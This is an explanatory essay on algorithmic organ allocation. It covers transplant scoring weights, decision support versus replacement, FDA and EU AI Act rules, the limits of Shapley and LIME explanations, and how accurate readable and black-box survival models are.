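The network's lung committee chose these weights through an unusually open process. It invited professionals, patients and the public to compare the considerations in pairs and say how much more important one was than the other. Analysts converted the answers into weights. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then helped the committee see how changing one weight would affect different goals. Other analysts simulated the results, and the public commented on the proposal.

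Even so, the score put people with blood type O at a disadvantage. They can generally receive lungs only from type O donors, whose lungs are compatible with every blood type. The previous rules protected them by offering lungs within each distance zone first to candidates with the donor's blood type. The new score replaced that priority with points, which other considerations could outweigh.

Suppose two candidates in the nearest zone are competing for lungs from a type O donor. The type O candidate has 30 points, including those for blood type, and the type A candidate has 31 (both totals are invented). The old rules would have put the type O candidate first. The new score puts the type A candidate first, although he could also have taken lungs from a type A donor. Anyone could read that blood type was worth up to five points, but to know whether five was enough, they also needed to know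 how close together candidates' other points were and who was competing for type O lungs.

The transplant network monitored transplants after the launch and noticed that type O candidates were getting lungs at a lower rate than before. The lung committee was already following the results and could propose a remedy. In late September 2023, about six months after the score came into use, the network gave type O candidates more points relative to candidates with other blood types.

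### What reading a weight can reveal

The race coefficient was easy to question, once people tried, because the formula named the group and applied a single multiplier to it. The weight on age in the liver score was much less revealing. A doctor who read it would probably have agreed that the risk of dying without a transplant rises with age. The problem came from combining that weight with a five-year limit, which was not one of the weights.

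A committee could look for faults of this kind by entering the same patient as a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old, much as Attia and colleagues did with cancer. It would also need results for whole groups, because comparing two patients would not reveal the competition for type O lungs. A hospital that lists a few dozen people a year might wait a long time for a clear pattern in its own results.

Monitoring also helps only if people look at the right outcomes. The UK service reported regularly on its liver scheme, but the scheme's stated aims were fewer deaths on the waiting list and more life-years, and the early figures on deaths were good. Giving more livers to older patients could look like success because they were the most likely to die waiting. The lung committee acted sooner, partly because it had plainly not intended the transplant rate among type O candidates to fall.

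Some allocation rules have no weights to examine. Until December 2026, the UK placed children behind adults in the queue for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. According to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026), children were waiting five times as long as adults. After pressure from doctors and families, NHS Blood and Transplant announced on 2 December that it would give children much higher priority from the following week.

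## When a system supports a decision and when it replaces it

Doctors could not override the UK liver score, so the formula decided who got the first offer of a liver. A selection committee that receives a similar score as advice can disagree with it, at least formally. The argument for stated weights depends on this freedom, because a committee that always follows a system cannot learn from disagreeing with it.

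Savulescu, one of the ethicists behind that argument, had earlier proposed with Maslen an AI adviser that would make people aware of their biases and advise them on the right course of action (*Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, 2015). Such an adviser provides decision support, meaning that people still weigh the case and can depart from the advice for reasons. In decision replacement, the system's output settles the matter, either because the rules require it or because in practice nobody departs from it.

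The German government's Data Ethics Commission (2019) divided decisions into three classes. The table is based on the summary in *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022), with examples from allocation added.

| Class | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm-based | Decide with the system's help | A committee discusses a score and may rank the patients differently |
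| Algorithm-driven | Decide, but the system leaves them little room | A tired surgeon has minutes to respond to a bare recommendation |
| Algorithm-determined | Nothing | Software ranks every listed patient for a kidney |

Algorithm-driven decisions are the hardest to recognise, because a person still makes the final choice.

### An alert that dispatchers ignored

Amann and colleagues applied the scheme to an AI system that analyses calls to Copenhagen's emergency line. When it detects a cardiac arrest, it alerts the dispatcher, who can tell the caller to start chest compressions. Survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without them. Dispatchers recognise about 75% of cardiac arrests on their own. In a study of past calls, the system detected more of them, and faster, sometimes by minutes.

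A randomised trial then compared dispatchers who received the alerts with dispatchers who didn't, and found no significant difference in how many cardiac arrests they recognised. Dispatchers knew how well the system had performed but rarely responded adequately to its alerts. Amann and colleagues suspect the dispatchers didn't trust it, partly because it raised many false alarms and never showed what had triggered an alert.

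False alarms are hard to avoid because cardiac arrests make up less than 1% of calls. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 calls concern a cardiac arrest, and a system catches 85 of these but also raises an alarm on 2% of the other 9,900 calls. It would produce 198 false alarms, and only 30% of its alerts would be right. A dispatcher who ignored most alerts would usually be correct, but some of the patients who were in cardiac arrest would die.

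Amann and colleagues argue that a dispatcher who disagrees with an unexplained alert can only obey or ignore it, because they have no reasons to weigh against their own impression. They therefore class the system as algorithm-driven, although its developers meant it to support dispatchers' decisions. They add that patients might even do better if dispatchers had no part in the decision.

This slightly overstates the dispatcher's difficulty, because the protocol requires dispatchers to respond to an alert by asking again whether the patient is conscious and breathing. The answer gives them new evidence even if they know nothing about the model. An unexplained alert can therefore support a decision if people have a quick way to check it. Allocation advice is harder to check, because no question a clinician asks patient B can establish whether B should rank above patient A.

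It is also uncertain whether explanations would have helped. Amann and colleagues held workshops and compared a scenario with explanations to one without, but they did not test a system that gives explanations on dispatchers. They suggest highlighting the words that led to the alert, but acknowledge that such highlights can misrepresent how the model works. In most of the experiments on clinicians, explanations added little beyond the predictions themselves.

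### How to tell support from replacement

A hospital can't tell which kind of system it has from the wording of its policy. Four practical tests would help.

Whether a system supports a decision or replaces it depends partly on whether people have time to think. A selection committee can often postpone a case until its next meeting, while a transplant team has an hour to respond to a kidney offer and a dispatcher has seconds. But people may not use the time they have. The intensive-care doctors who received dose recommendations with explanations spent no longer on each patient than they did without any advice.

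A hospital should also ask whether the people deciding have information that the system doesn't use. The child protection teams in Colorado heard the new allegation, which their risk score excluded, so they had good reason to depart from the score in some cases. A committee that sees only the three numbers in the formula has much less basis for disputing a prediction, though it can still dispute a weight without any extra facts.

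People also need the power to depart from the advice and the willingness to do so. A surgeon may be free to reject a recommendation but expect trouble if the patient then dies. Following the system would feel safer, since nobody is likely to ask why she agreed with it.

The fourth test is whether the record of departures from the system's advice, with the reasons for them, shows that people examine the advice. The number of departures is not enough to show this. Suppose two committees each receive 200 recommendations, 20 of which rely on a wrong test result, and each committee departs from 20. One committee could have rejected the 20 faulty recommendations, while the other rejected 20 that did not contain the error.

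| | Departures from the 20 faulty recommendations | Departures from the 180 sound ones |
|---|---|---|
| First committee | 14 | 6 |
| Second committee | 2 | 18 |

Both committees reject 10% of the advice, but the second rejects faulty and sound recommendations at the same rate. A hospital wouldn't normally know which recommendations were faulty, so it would have to audit a sample or include some invented patients with deliberate mistakes in their files. If a committee has followed hundreds of recommendations without rejecting any, the system has probably replaced its judgement, unless the advice was almost always right.

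### Handing over a moral choice

Willingness is the hardest of these conditions to guarantee. Some people will give a machine a moral decision they would otherwise have to make themselves, even though people often say machines should not make such decisions. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two online experiments on this with 5,639 participants. Participants chose between a $5 donation that would buy a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation that would buy vitamin A supplements for seven children. The mosquito net was the default.

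Before choosing, participants could hand the decision to a delegate, in which case they would never learn the outcome. The delegate was another participant for some and an AI for others. In the first experiment and part of the second, the researchers actually made the donation for one in ten participants. The rest of the second experiment was hypothetical.

| Experiment | Delegated to a person | Delegated to AI |
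|---|---|---|
| First, mostly students | 6.8% | 17.0% |
| Second, Germany and the US | 18.3% | 27.8% |
| Second, real donations only | 15.9% | 29.7% |
| Second, hypothetical donations only | 20.7% | 25.9% |

When the donation was real, people delegated more often to AI and less often to another person. Those who could delegate to AI also rated its ability to make such decisions slightly higher when the donation was real (2.81 out of 5, compared with 2.63). Hüholt and Szech conclude that people improved their opinion of the AI to justify giving it the responsibility. The researchers assigned participants to the conditions at random, so the difference in ratings probably doesn't reflect opinions that people already held.

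In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said they did so because they thought it would make a better decision. They had little basis for this belief, since the researchers had told them nothing about the AI's quality. It was a neural network trained to imitate other participants' choices, so it had no moral expertise that the human delegates lacked.

People also delegated more often when they found the choice difficult. In the second experiment, 17% of those who found the decision very easy delegated it, compared with 41% of those who found it very difficult. This is worrying for selection committees, which have the most to gain from deliberating about hard cases. However, most participants made the decision themselves even when an AI was available. They were also choosing between charities, with no patient or colleague to answer to.

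Another experiment compared AI and human experts as advisers and as decision-makers. Participants considered the human experts more morally trustworthy but the AI more capable, and they accepted the AI's recommendations and decisions more often. They also held the AI less responsible than a human expert and assigned some responsibility to its programmers and sellers. Committee members who thought this way might feel less need to examine a recommendation, since they would place part of the blame for a mistake on people outside the hospital.

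### The authority objection

Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, argue that hospitals can't give ethical advice from an AI the right amount of authority. They describe a 17-year-old with HIV who began refusing the drugs that kept him well. His nurses were equally distressed by the thought of letting him stop and the thought of forcing him to continue. A clinical ethicist helped them see that forcing a patient to take a single life-saving dose might be justified, but that this patient would need the drugs twice a day indefinitely. The drugs would work in the long term only if he cooperated.

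Suppose the nurses had consulted an AI instead. If they were free to ignore its recommendation, Byrnes and Robinson expect that the nurses would follow it only when they already agreed, which would make it pointless. If they had to follow it, nobody could stop a bad recommendation, even one caused by a typing error in the patient's data. Hiring ethicists to check the advice would remove the main reason for buying the system, which was to save money on ethicists.

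Byrnes and Robinson make a philosophical argument and did not observe how staff behave. Their claim about optional advice conflicts with the trolley experiments, in which ChatGPT swayed people who were free to ignore it. Staff may therefore treat advice as authoritative even if the hospital tells them it is optional. Optional advice would then be less pointless than Byrnes and Robinson suppose, but also more dangerous.

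Demaree-Cotton and colleagues would reply that a committee can learn from advice it rejects if it can see the weights. Byrnes and Robinson argue that weights don't explain enough. They compare saying that autonomy outweighed the benefit of treatment to saying that a football team won because it scored more points. They are right that a weight of 0.5 on urgency doesn't explain why 0.5 was chosen. A national policy committee can publish its reasons when it sets a weight, but when a system learns its weights from past verdicts, as METHAD does, there are no such reasons to publish.

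A committee that sees where it differs from the system might still find its own reasons. The university staff who noticed how heavily past admissions had relied on one test started questioning the practice without needing a justification from the model.

Byrnes and Robinson argue that the same problem doesn't arise with human ethicists, whose advice clinicians can also ignore, because clinicians feel pressure to respond to someone who gives reasons and can reply to objections. A hospital could create some of this pressure by letting staff depart from a system's advice only if they record why. But if only departures required a written reason, busy staff might follow the advice to avoid the paperwork. Requiring a short reason for agreement as well would remove that incentive.

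### Leaving only the uncertain cases to people

A system could also decide the clear cases and leave people more time for the others. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, designed such a system for deceased donors' kidneys in the US. It would advise procurement organisations on whether to follow the national ranking when offering a kidney or bypass it. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered in 2023 never reached a patient, but bypassing the ranking is unfair to the patients at the top.

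The system estimates p, the probability that someone will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. The researchers assigned a cost of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in sequence, and a cost of β to bypassing the ranking for a kidney that would have found a taker. The expected cost is 1 − p for keeping the kidney in sequence and βp for bypassing. The system should therefore keep it in sequence when:

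1 − p ≤ βp, or equivalently p ≥ 1 / (1 + β)

The researchers mainly used β = 0.5, which puts the threshold at two-thirds. The choice of β is a value judgement about how to weigh respecting the ranking against saving a kidney. With β = 1, the threshold would be one-half, and a kidney with a 60% chance of early acceptance would stay in sequence instead of leaving it.

Two interpretable models, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules, each produce a 99% confidence interval for p. A model recommends an action only if the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold. If neither model recommends an action, or if their recommendations conflict, the system refers the kidney for human review. The table gives three of the tree's rules in simplified form. The risk index runs from 0% to 100%, and higher values mean a lower-quality kidney.

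| Kidney | Interval for p | The tree's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk index above 90.5%, extensive scarring and damaged blood vessels | 3% to 7% | Bypass the ranking |
| Risk index of 41.5% or less, fairly normal creatinine, some scarring | 49% to 71% | None |
| Risk index of 78.5% to 90.5%, little scarring, several other conditions | 50% to 66% | Bypass the ranking |

Pollack and colleagues tested the system on the records of 21,574 kidneys. The two models recommended the same action for 79.4% of them, and only one model made a recommendation for another 14.2%. The system therefore used readable rules to decide 93.5% of the cases and deferred the other 6.5%. Its overall accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 81.5% for a black box that decided every case, so readability reduced accuracy only slightly.

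But the system was often wrong about the cases it settled with only one model. When only the tree made a recommendation, it was right 56.5% of the time. The black box was right on 70.4% of the deferred kidneys. So the system was deciding some cases that it handled badly and deferring others that a model could handle better.

The third rule in the table helps explain this. Between half and two-thirds of such kidneys would be accepted early, yet the rule bypasses the ranking because its whole interval lies just below the threshold. The system has estimated the probability precisely enough to apply β, but someone who cared more about respecting the ranking would choose differently. The system defers cases when its estimate is uncertain, but not when the answer depends on a disputed value judgment. It could also defer any kidney whose interval overlaps the range from one-half to two-thirds, the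 thresholds for β = 1 and β = 0.5.

The researchers used the black box as a substitute for human reviewers, so nobody knows how well people would handle the deferred cases. They estimate that the system would have flagged 70.1% of the better-quality kidneys that went unused. Flagging those kidneys would not necessarily have saved them, because the system does not determine who should receive a kidney that leaves the sequence.

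The "deviate" in the paper's title refers to rules that reproduce bad habits. The researchers had an AI agent select 20 publications and compare 113 of the models' rules with them. The agent recommended provisionally keeping 62 rules, referring 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for eight. One of these eight rules bypasses the ranking for kidneys with a low risk index but very high creatinine, a sign of sudden kidney injury. Recent studies suggest that such kidneys can last as well as others.

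Six of the eight rules concerned sudden kidney injury, which is unsurprising because the researchers had told the agent to prioritise rules of this type. The proposed correction, keeping these kidneys in sequence, could also cause more of them to go to waste if surgeons kept refusing them. Studies showing that a kidney would work well don't establish that surgeons will accept it.

Even so, experts can examine 113 rules much more carefully than thousands of individual kidneys. If they approved the rules and let the system apply them, the algorithm would determine each decision and people would deliberate beforehand, as they do when they write the national ranking policy. Stated weights or rules could help them deliberate, but would do little to improve the reasoning of staff who handle a particular kidney.

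### What US law requires

US law makes a similar distinction when it determines which software counts as a medical device. A 2016 statute exempts some decision-support software, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains how it interprets the exemption in non-binding guidance. Under the current version, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), exempt software must meet four conditions:

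- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It uses medical information about a patient or other medical information, such as clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

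For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the software's inputs, general method, underlying data and test results. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. These recommendations apply however complex or secret the software is, and the FDA does not specifically ask for model weights. In one of its examples, software fails the condition partly because clinicians can't find out which variables most influenced its recommendations. A black box might therefore qualify if its developers provided enough information.

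The FDA does not think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for an independent review. It adds that urgency increases automation bias. According to the National Law Review, the FDA first explicitly considered time pressure and the level of automation under this condition in January 2026.

Two of the FDA's examples are close to allocation decisions. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, if professionals use it for planning and it relies on accepted clinical evidence. But it treats software that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre as a device. None of its examples ranks patients for a scarce treatment.

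A tool for responding to kidney offers within an hour would probably count as time-critical, since the FDA denies lenient treatment even to software that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours. A tool for a selection committee would have a better chance of exemption. Hospitals could still use software that didn't meet the conditions for exemption, but the FDA would regulate it as a device.

The FDA's exemption depends on what developers intend the software to let clinicians do. A committee could approve every recommendation without reading its basis, and the software would still qualify. The FDA's conditions cover time and access to information well, but they don't require hospitals to check whether anyone departs from the advice.

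### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act puts more emphasis on the power to depart from a system's output. For systems it classifies as high-risk, the people overseeing them must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes classifying emergency calls and triaging emergency patients, so it would probably cover the Copenhagen system. AI in medical devices can also be high-risk under separate product-safety provisions.

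These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the changes are in force. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses, and on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for regulated products. None of the 11 changes the guide describes alters the articles on human oversight or explanation. For medical devices, though, the law firm COBALT notes that the European Commission may reduce the Act's requirements where other laws already give equivalent protection.

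The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a significant decision based on a listed high-risk system harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, so a patient who lost a place on a waiting list because of software classified only as a medical device might have no such right. Even patients who had the right might not learn the weights, since the main elements of a decision could be much less detailed.

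The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Having a doctor sign every decision may not be enough for a hospital to avoid this restriction. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The case concerned credit, not medicine, but a selection committee that nearly always followed a score could face the same argument. In July 2026, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that a proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process.

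## Models whose weights cannot be read

Even if a hospital gives its selection committee time to think and the power to depart from advice, the members may have nothing to examine. Advice from a neural network doesn't include an explicit weight on urgency, such as 0.5, that they could accept or dispute. Matching donor livers to recipients is a good example, because researchers have spent more than a decade training neural networks to do it.

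The MELD score predicts who will die soon without a transplant, but not how a particular liver will do in a particular patient. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) explain in *“Just” accuracy?* that a patient with a good outlook who receives a poor liver may soon need another, while a patient with a poor outlook may die with an excellent liver that could have worked for years in someone else. A neural network can learn which combinations of donor and recipient go badly, which was a medical reason to try using one.

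A simple neural network passes the facts about donor and recipient to a layer of hidden units. Each unit multiplies every fact by a separate weight, adds up the results and applies a nonlinear function to the total. An output unit then combines the hidden units' results into a prediction, such as the chance that the graft will last a year. With 50 facts and 20 hidden units, the network has 1,020 weights (50 × 20 + 20). The donor's age affects the prediction through all 20 hidden units, and its effect through each unit depends on the other facts. A committee could therefore read all 1,020 weights and still not know how much the donor's age counted for patient A.

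Some designs are partly readable. *Crossroads in Liver Transplantation* describes one in which a rule-based system combines the outputs of two networks. A committee could read and debate the rules but could not see how the networks computed the numbers the rules use.

### How Shapley attribution works

Developers usually add a post-hoc explanation to these models. The most popular kind uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a team's winnings among its players. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes how researchers adapted the formula to AI by treating the features of a case as the players and the model's output as the winnings. Each feature's share of the output is called its attribution.

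The calculation starts from a baseline, such as an average patient. A program changes the features one at a time from their baseline values to the actual patient's values and records how much each change moves the output. The effect of a change can depend on which features have already changed, so the program repeats this for every possible order and averages the results:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

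Here φᵢ is the attribution for feature i, n is the number of features, and S is a set of features that have already changed. The sum covers every S that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have the patient's values. The fraction is the share of feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

An invented model calculates the risk from a donor liver using two features, the amount of fat in the liver and its time in cold storage, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The risk is fat × storage, so a liver is safe if it is lean or arrives quickly. The liver on offer scores 1 on both features, which gives a risk of 1. The baseline is 0 on both.

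| Order of changes | Effect of fat | Effect of storage |
|---|---|---|
| Fat first, then storage | 0 | 1 |
| Storage first, then fat | 1 | 0 |
| **Average (attribution)** | **0.5** | **0.5** |

Each feature gets 0.5, although neither of them produces any risk alone.

Two features give four sets to evaluate, but the 28 variables that the UK liver score uses would give about 268 million, so software such as SHAP has to take shortcuts. One version samples some of the sets and fits the attributions to the results. It fills in the features left out of each set with values from other patients' records.

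### Why an attribution is not a weight

A surgeon who read these attributions as weights would expect faster transport to remove half of the risk. It would remove all of it, because the model multiplies fat by storage, and 1 × 0 = 0. Faster transport would remove half of the risk if the model were 0.5 × fat + 0.5 × storage. For this liver, that second model gives the same risk and the same two attributions, so the surgeon could not tell from the screen which model the hospital was using.

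The attributions also depend on the baseline. If the hospital's usual livers are fatty but arrive quickly, a developer might choose a baseline of 1 for fat and 0 for storage. Fat would then get an attribution of 0 and storage an attribution of 1, even though the liver, the model and the predicted risk are unchanged. A committee seeing the 0 might conclude that fat didn't matter, although the predicted risk would fall to 0 if this liver had no fat.

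Attributions cause much less trouble in the additive score for patients A and B, because the weights can be recovered from them. If the average patient has 0.5 on benefit, B's attribution for benefit is 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.12. Dividing this by the difference of 0.4 gives the weight of 0.3, and the same calculation gives the same weight for every other patient. The fat-and-storage model has no such constant weight.

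This matters for the argument that a committee can learn by comparing its weights with a system's. If a member says that benefit deserves a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.3, the others can ask why. An attribution of 0.5 to fat in this liver can't sensibly be debated that way, because it is a share of an output that the two features produced together, so no member can argue that fat deserved 0.3. A member could object that the model overstates the risk of storing fatty livers, but that is a claim about medicine, and the attributions don't help the committee assess it.

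### Explanations that contradict each other

LIME, another common method, creates many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that its results depend on how much the copies differ from the original and can change from one sample of copies to the next. For the invented liver, copies very close to the original would give weights of about 1 for fat and 1 for storage, twice the Shapley attributions. Both answers are correct, because LIME measures how fast the risk changes near this liver, while the Shapley value divides up the whole difference from the baseline.

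Such conflicts are common on real data. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the median correlation between the methods' rankings of features was below 0.5. The same paper argues that most of these disagreements are to be expected because the methods calculate different quantities, and it recommends checking that two methods use the same baseline and the same definition of a missing feature before concluding that they conflict. This is good advice for a statistician, but a committee with 15 minutes for each patient will see only the explanation the vendor chose.

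Even a single method's attributions can change for reasons unrelated to the patient. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites work showing that SHAP's results shift when developers record age in bands instead of years. According to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), models that make the same predictions can have different SHAP attributions. A hospital that replaced one network with an equally accurate one might therefore have to give the same patient a different explanation.

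A dishonest developer could exploit SHAP and LIME to hide a model's discrimination. Both methods run the model on artificial cases, some of which no hospital would see, such as a patient with one person's age and another's blood tests. Researchers have shown that a developer can build a model that discriminates between real people but not on the artificial cases, so the explanations look harmless.

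### What attributions cannot establish

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that these difficulties go beyond defects in particular software. Their main theorem covers every method that, like SHAP, is both complete and linear, properties that developers usually advertise as strengths. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and its average output at baseline. A linear method treats each feature separately whenever the model is a sum of separate parts.

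Bilodeau and colleagues consider someone who uses the attributions to answer a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether its output would rise if one feature rose slightly. The person's sensitivity is the share of correct answers among models for which the right answer is "yes", and their specificity is the same share among models for which it is "no". A person who ignored the attributions and said "yes" at random 70% of the time would have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%, for a total of 100%. The theorem states that, in the worst case, no way of reading the attributions achieves a higher total.

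Suppose a network predicts survival from body mass index alone, giving 60% at an index of 17, 90% at 25 and 85% at 30. For a patient at 30 and a baseline of 17, completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference between the two predictions, which is +25 points. But the prediction is falling at 30 and would rise if the patient lost weight, so a reader who naturally took +25 to mean that a higher index was good for this patient would be wrong. The clinician wants to know how the prediction changes near 30, and the attribution only compares 30 with 17.

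The theorem applies to models flexible enough to bend in this way, such as neural networks, and it concerns the worst case among them, so it doesn't show that every attribution misleads. Someone who knows that a model is roughly additive can read its attributions safely, but a committee can't learn this from the attributions alone. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. Doctors and researchers do draw the kind of inference that Bilodeau and colleagues warn about. One team studying clinical trials concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on patients' survival. A separate paper, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), gives examples in which features that matter to a prediction have Shapley values of exactly zero and features that don't matter have higher values.

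They suggest that anyone who wants to know how a model would respond to a change should make the change and run the model again. For the invented liver, setting storage to 0 shows that the whole risk disappears. Researchers found the UK liver score's problem with cancer patients this way. Such tests help to find mistakes, but each covers only one question, which a committee has to think of first.

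### Correlated variables and excluded traits

Hospitals might also want a ranking of the features that most influence a network's output overall, if only to check for ones that should have no influence. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no such ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated.

Suppose two blood tests carry nearly the same information. A developer who trains a model twice from different random starting points may get one version that relies mainly on the first test and another that relies mainly on the second, with equally good predictions. Any ranking of the tests by importance that stays the same for both versions is wrong about one of them, unless it calls the tests tied, which leaves the ranking incomplete. Caraker and colleagues had a computer check this proof, and they found unstable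 rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the attributions of about 25 separately trained models makes the ranking stable, but the ranking then includes ties.

A trait can also influence a model that never receives it, through variables correlated with it. Rueda and colleagues note that the developers of a liver network can leave out a patient's sex, ethnicity, occupation and place of residence, but that combinations of clinical variables may carry the same information. Suppose, for illustration, that three clinical variables each indicate the correct ethnic group for 75% of patients, independently of one another. The majority of the three would be correct for 84% of patients, and the majority of seven such variables for 93%. A network could learn such a combination without anyone intending it. Ethnicity would not appear in the explanation because it is not an input, and its influence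 would be spread over several blood tests that look clinically relevant.

A hospital can look for this problem without any explanation by comparing predictions with outcomes for each group, if it has recorded each patient's group. But Rueda and colleagues warn that such checks don't address inequalities already in the data. If patients from poor districts do worse after a transplant because their aftercare is worse, a network that predicts this correctly will pass an accuracy test and still rank them lower on the waiting list.

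A readable formula can also include the trait openly. Women tend to have less creatinine in their blood than men for the same degree of kidney disease, so older versions of the MELD score understated how ill they were. MELD 3.0, the newest version, adds 1.33 points if the patient is female, and anyone can see this correction and argue about its size.

### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

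These drawbacks might be worth accepting if neural networks predicted much better. Researchers usually compare models by AUC, which for survival is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who survived a better score than a randomly chosen patient who died. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

An early network for patients at King's College Hospital in London performed impressively, reaching 0.94 for graft survival at three months and 0.78 at a year, according to *Artificial intelligence in hepatology*. It used data from fewer than 900 transplants. When another team tried several methods on 39,189 US donor-recipient pairs, their network did worse than logistic regression, a readable method that adds up weighted features and converts the total to a probability. The table also includes a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision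 trees and is hard to read.

| Livers and survival period | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 3 months | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| US, 12 months | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| US, 5 years | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| São Paulo, 12 months | 0.60 | 0.60 | Dropped |

The last row comes from de Oliveira, Leal and colleagues' *Machine Learning for Predicting 12-Month Survival after Liver Transplantation* (2026). They had records of 7,098 transplants in the Brazilian state of São Paulo. They trained their final models on transplants from 2018 to 2021 and tested them on those from 2022, which resembles how a hospital would have to apply a model to later patients. Neural networks performed worse in preliminary tests and gave less reliable probabilities, so they were dropped. The remaining methods performed so similarly that the differences could easily be due to chance.

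None of the São Paulo models predicted survival well. By a standard measure of error in probabilities, logistic regression's error was only 2.5% lower than if every patient had been given the same chance of survival. Of the patients it flagged as likely to die within a year, 29% did, compared with 20% of all patients. The choice between a readable and an unreadable model matters less when neither can reliably distinguish patients who will survive from those who will die.

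The best recent evidence on the other side is *XGBoost Outperforms Traditional Transplant Regulatory Models Based on Regression* (Pettit, Cione and colleagues, 2026). XGBoost combines a long series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. On US data, it predicted one-year graft survival better than the official regression models for livers (0.71 against 0.62), kidneys (0.74 against 0.65) and hearts (0.70 against 0.58). For lungs, the difference could have been due to chance.

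This comparison favours XGBoost, however. Pettit and colleagues trained XGBoost on their data but used the published weights for the regression models. The regression models' predictions were also among the inputs that XGBoost relied on most. Some members of the team work for an AI company, InformAI. A fairer test would refit the regression to the same records with the same variables. Earlier studies closer to this design found little difference. In one study of 62,294 US transplants, regression and neural networks had the same error score, 0.180.

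Kidney transplant studies suggest that a model's measured accuracy depends more on the setting than on the method. *Machine Learning for Predicting Delayed Graft Function and Graft Survival*, a meta-analysis from November 2026, gives a median AUC for graft survival of 0.76 for machine learning and 0.72 for regression and clinical scores. The studies involved different patients, so even this small gap may not be due to the models. The gap between single-hospital studies (median 0.85) and those using registries or several hospitals (0.69) was four times as large, which helps explain why a network that performs well in one hospital may do worse elsewhere.

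Neural networks may be more useful for predicting who will die on the waiting list. *The applications of artificial intelligence in liver transplantation* reports gains of 0.05 to 0.16 over MELD, but the studies were small or had not been repeated on outside data. Readable models have also beaten MELD at this. *Smart match* describes OPOM, a single decision tree that predicts whether a patient will die or become too ill for a transplant within three months. It would have prevented an estimated 418 deaths. *Artificial Intelligence in Liver Transplantation* covers GEMA-AI, a neural network with only four variables, which its developers consider interpretable.

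Researchers can also build networks that people can read. *Predicting heart transplant outcomes using explainable artificial intelligence* presents an additive network for heart transplants that shows how much each factor contributed to a prediction. A purely additive model uses a separate curve to determine each variable's contribution, so a doctor can see, for example, at what donor age the risk starts to climb. However, such a model can't represent a risk that exists only in combination, such as fat × storage, unless its developers add that pair as a further term.

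Using readable rules lowered the accuracy of Pollack and colleagues' system for hard-to-place kidneys by 1.3 percentage points. On present evidence, therefore, a hospital that wants to use a black-box model to predict transplant survival should first have to show that a refitted regression does worse on the hospital's own recent patients.

### Whether accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should care more about whether an AI system is accurate than about whether anyone can explain it. Rueda and colleagues report his argument that medicine has always relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone knew its mechanism and still cannot fully explain lithium, but they justify such treatments by testing them. London adds that ordinary statistical models also rest on associations and do not identify causes,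 so it would be inconsistent to demand more of machine learning. Insisting on explanations could harm patients if it led hospitals to choose less accurate systems.

London's comparison works well for a diagnosis. If a validated network detects a tumour that a radiologist missed, the patient gains from its accuracy and has little reason to reject it as unexplained, just as a patient who takes lithium accepts an unexplained treatment for her own sake. Allocation differs because helping one patient disadvantages another. A patient passed over for a liver is asked to accept an unexplained prediction for someone else's sake.

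Testing can also establish less about an allocation model than about a drug. Follow-up can show whether patient B's graft lasted, but not how long the same liver would have lasted in patient A. Follow-up also cannot confirm a value judgement, so if developers train a network to produce a complete ranking, accuracy tests cannot check the value judgements it has learned.

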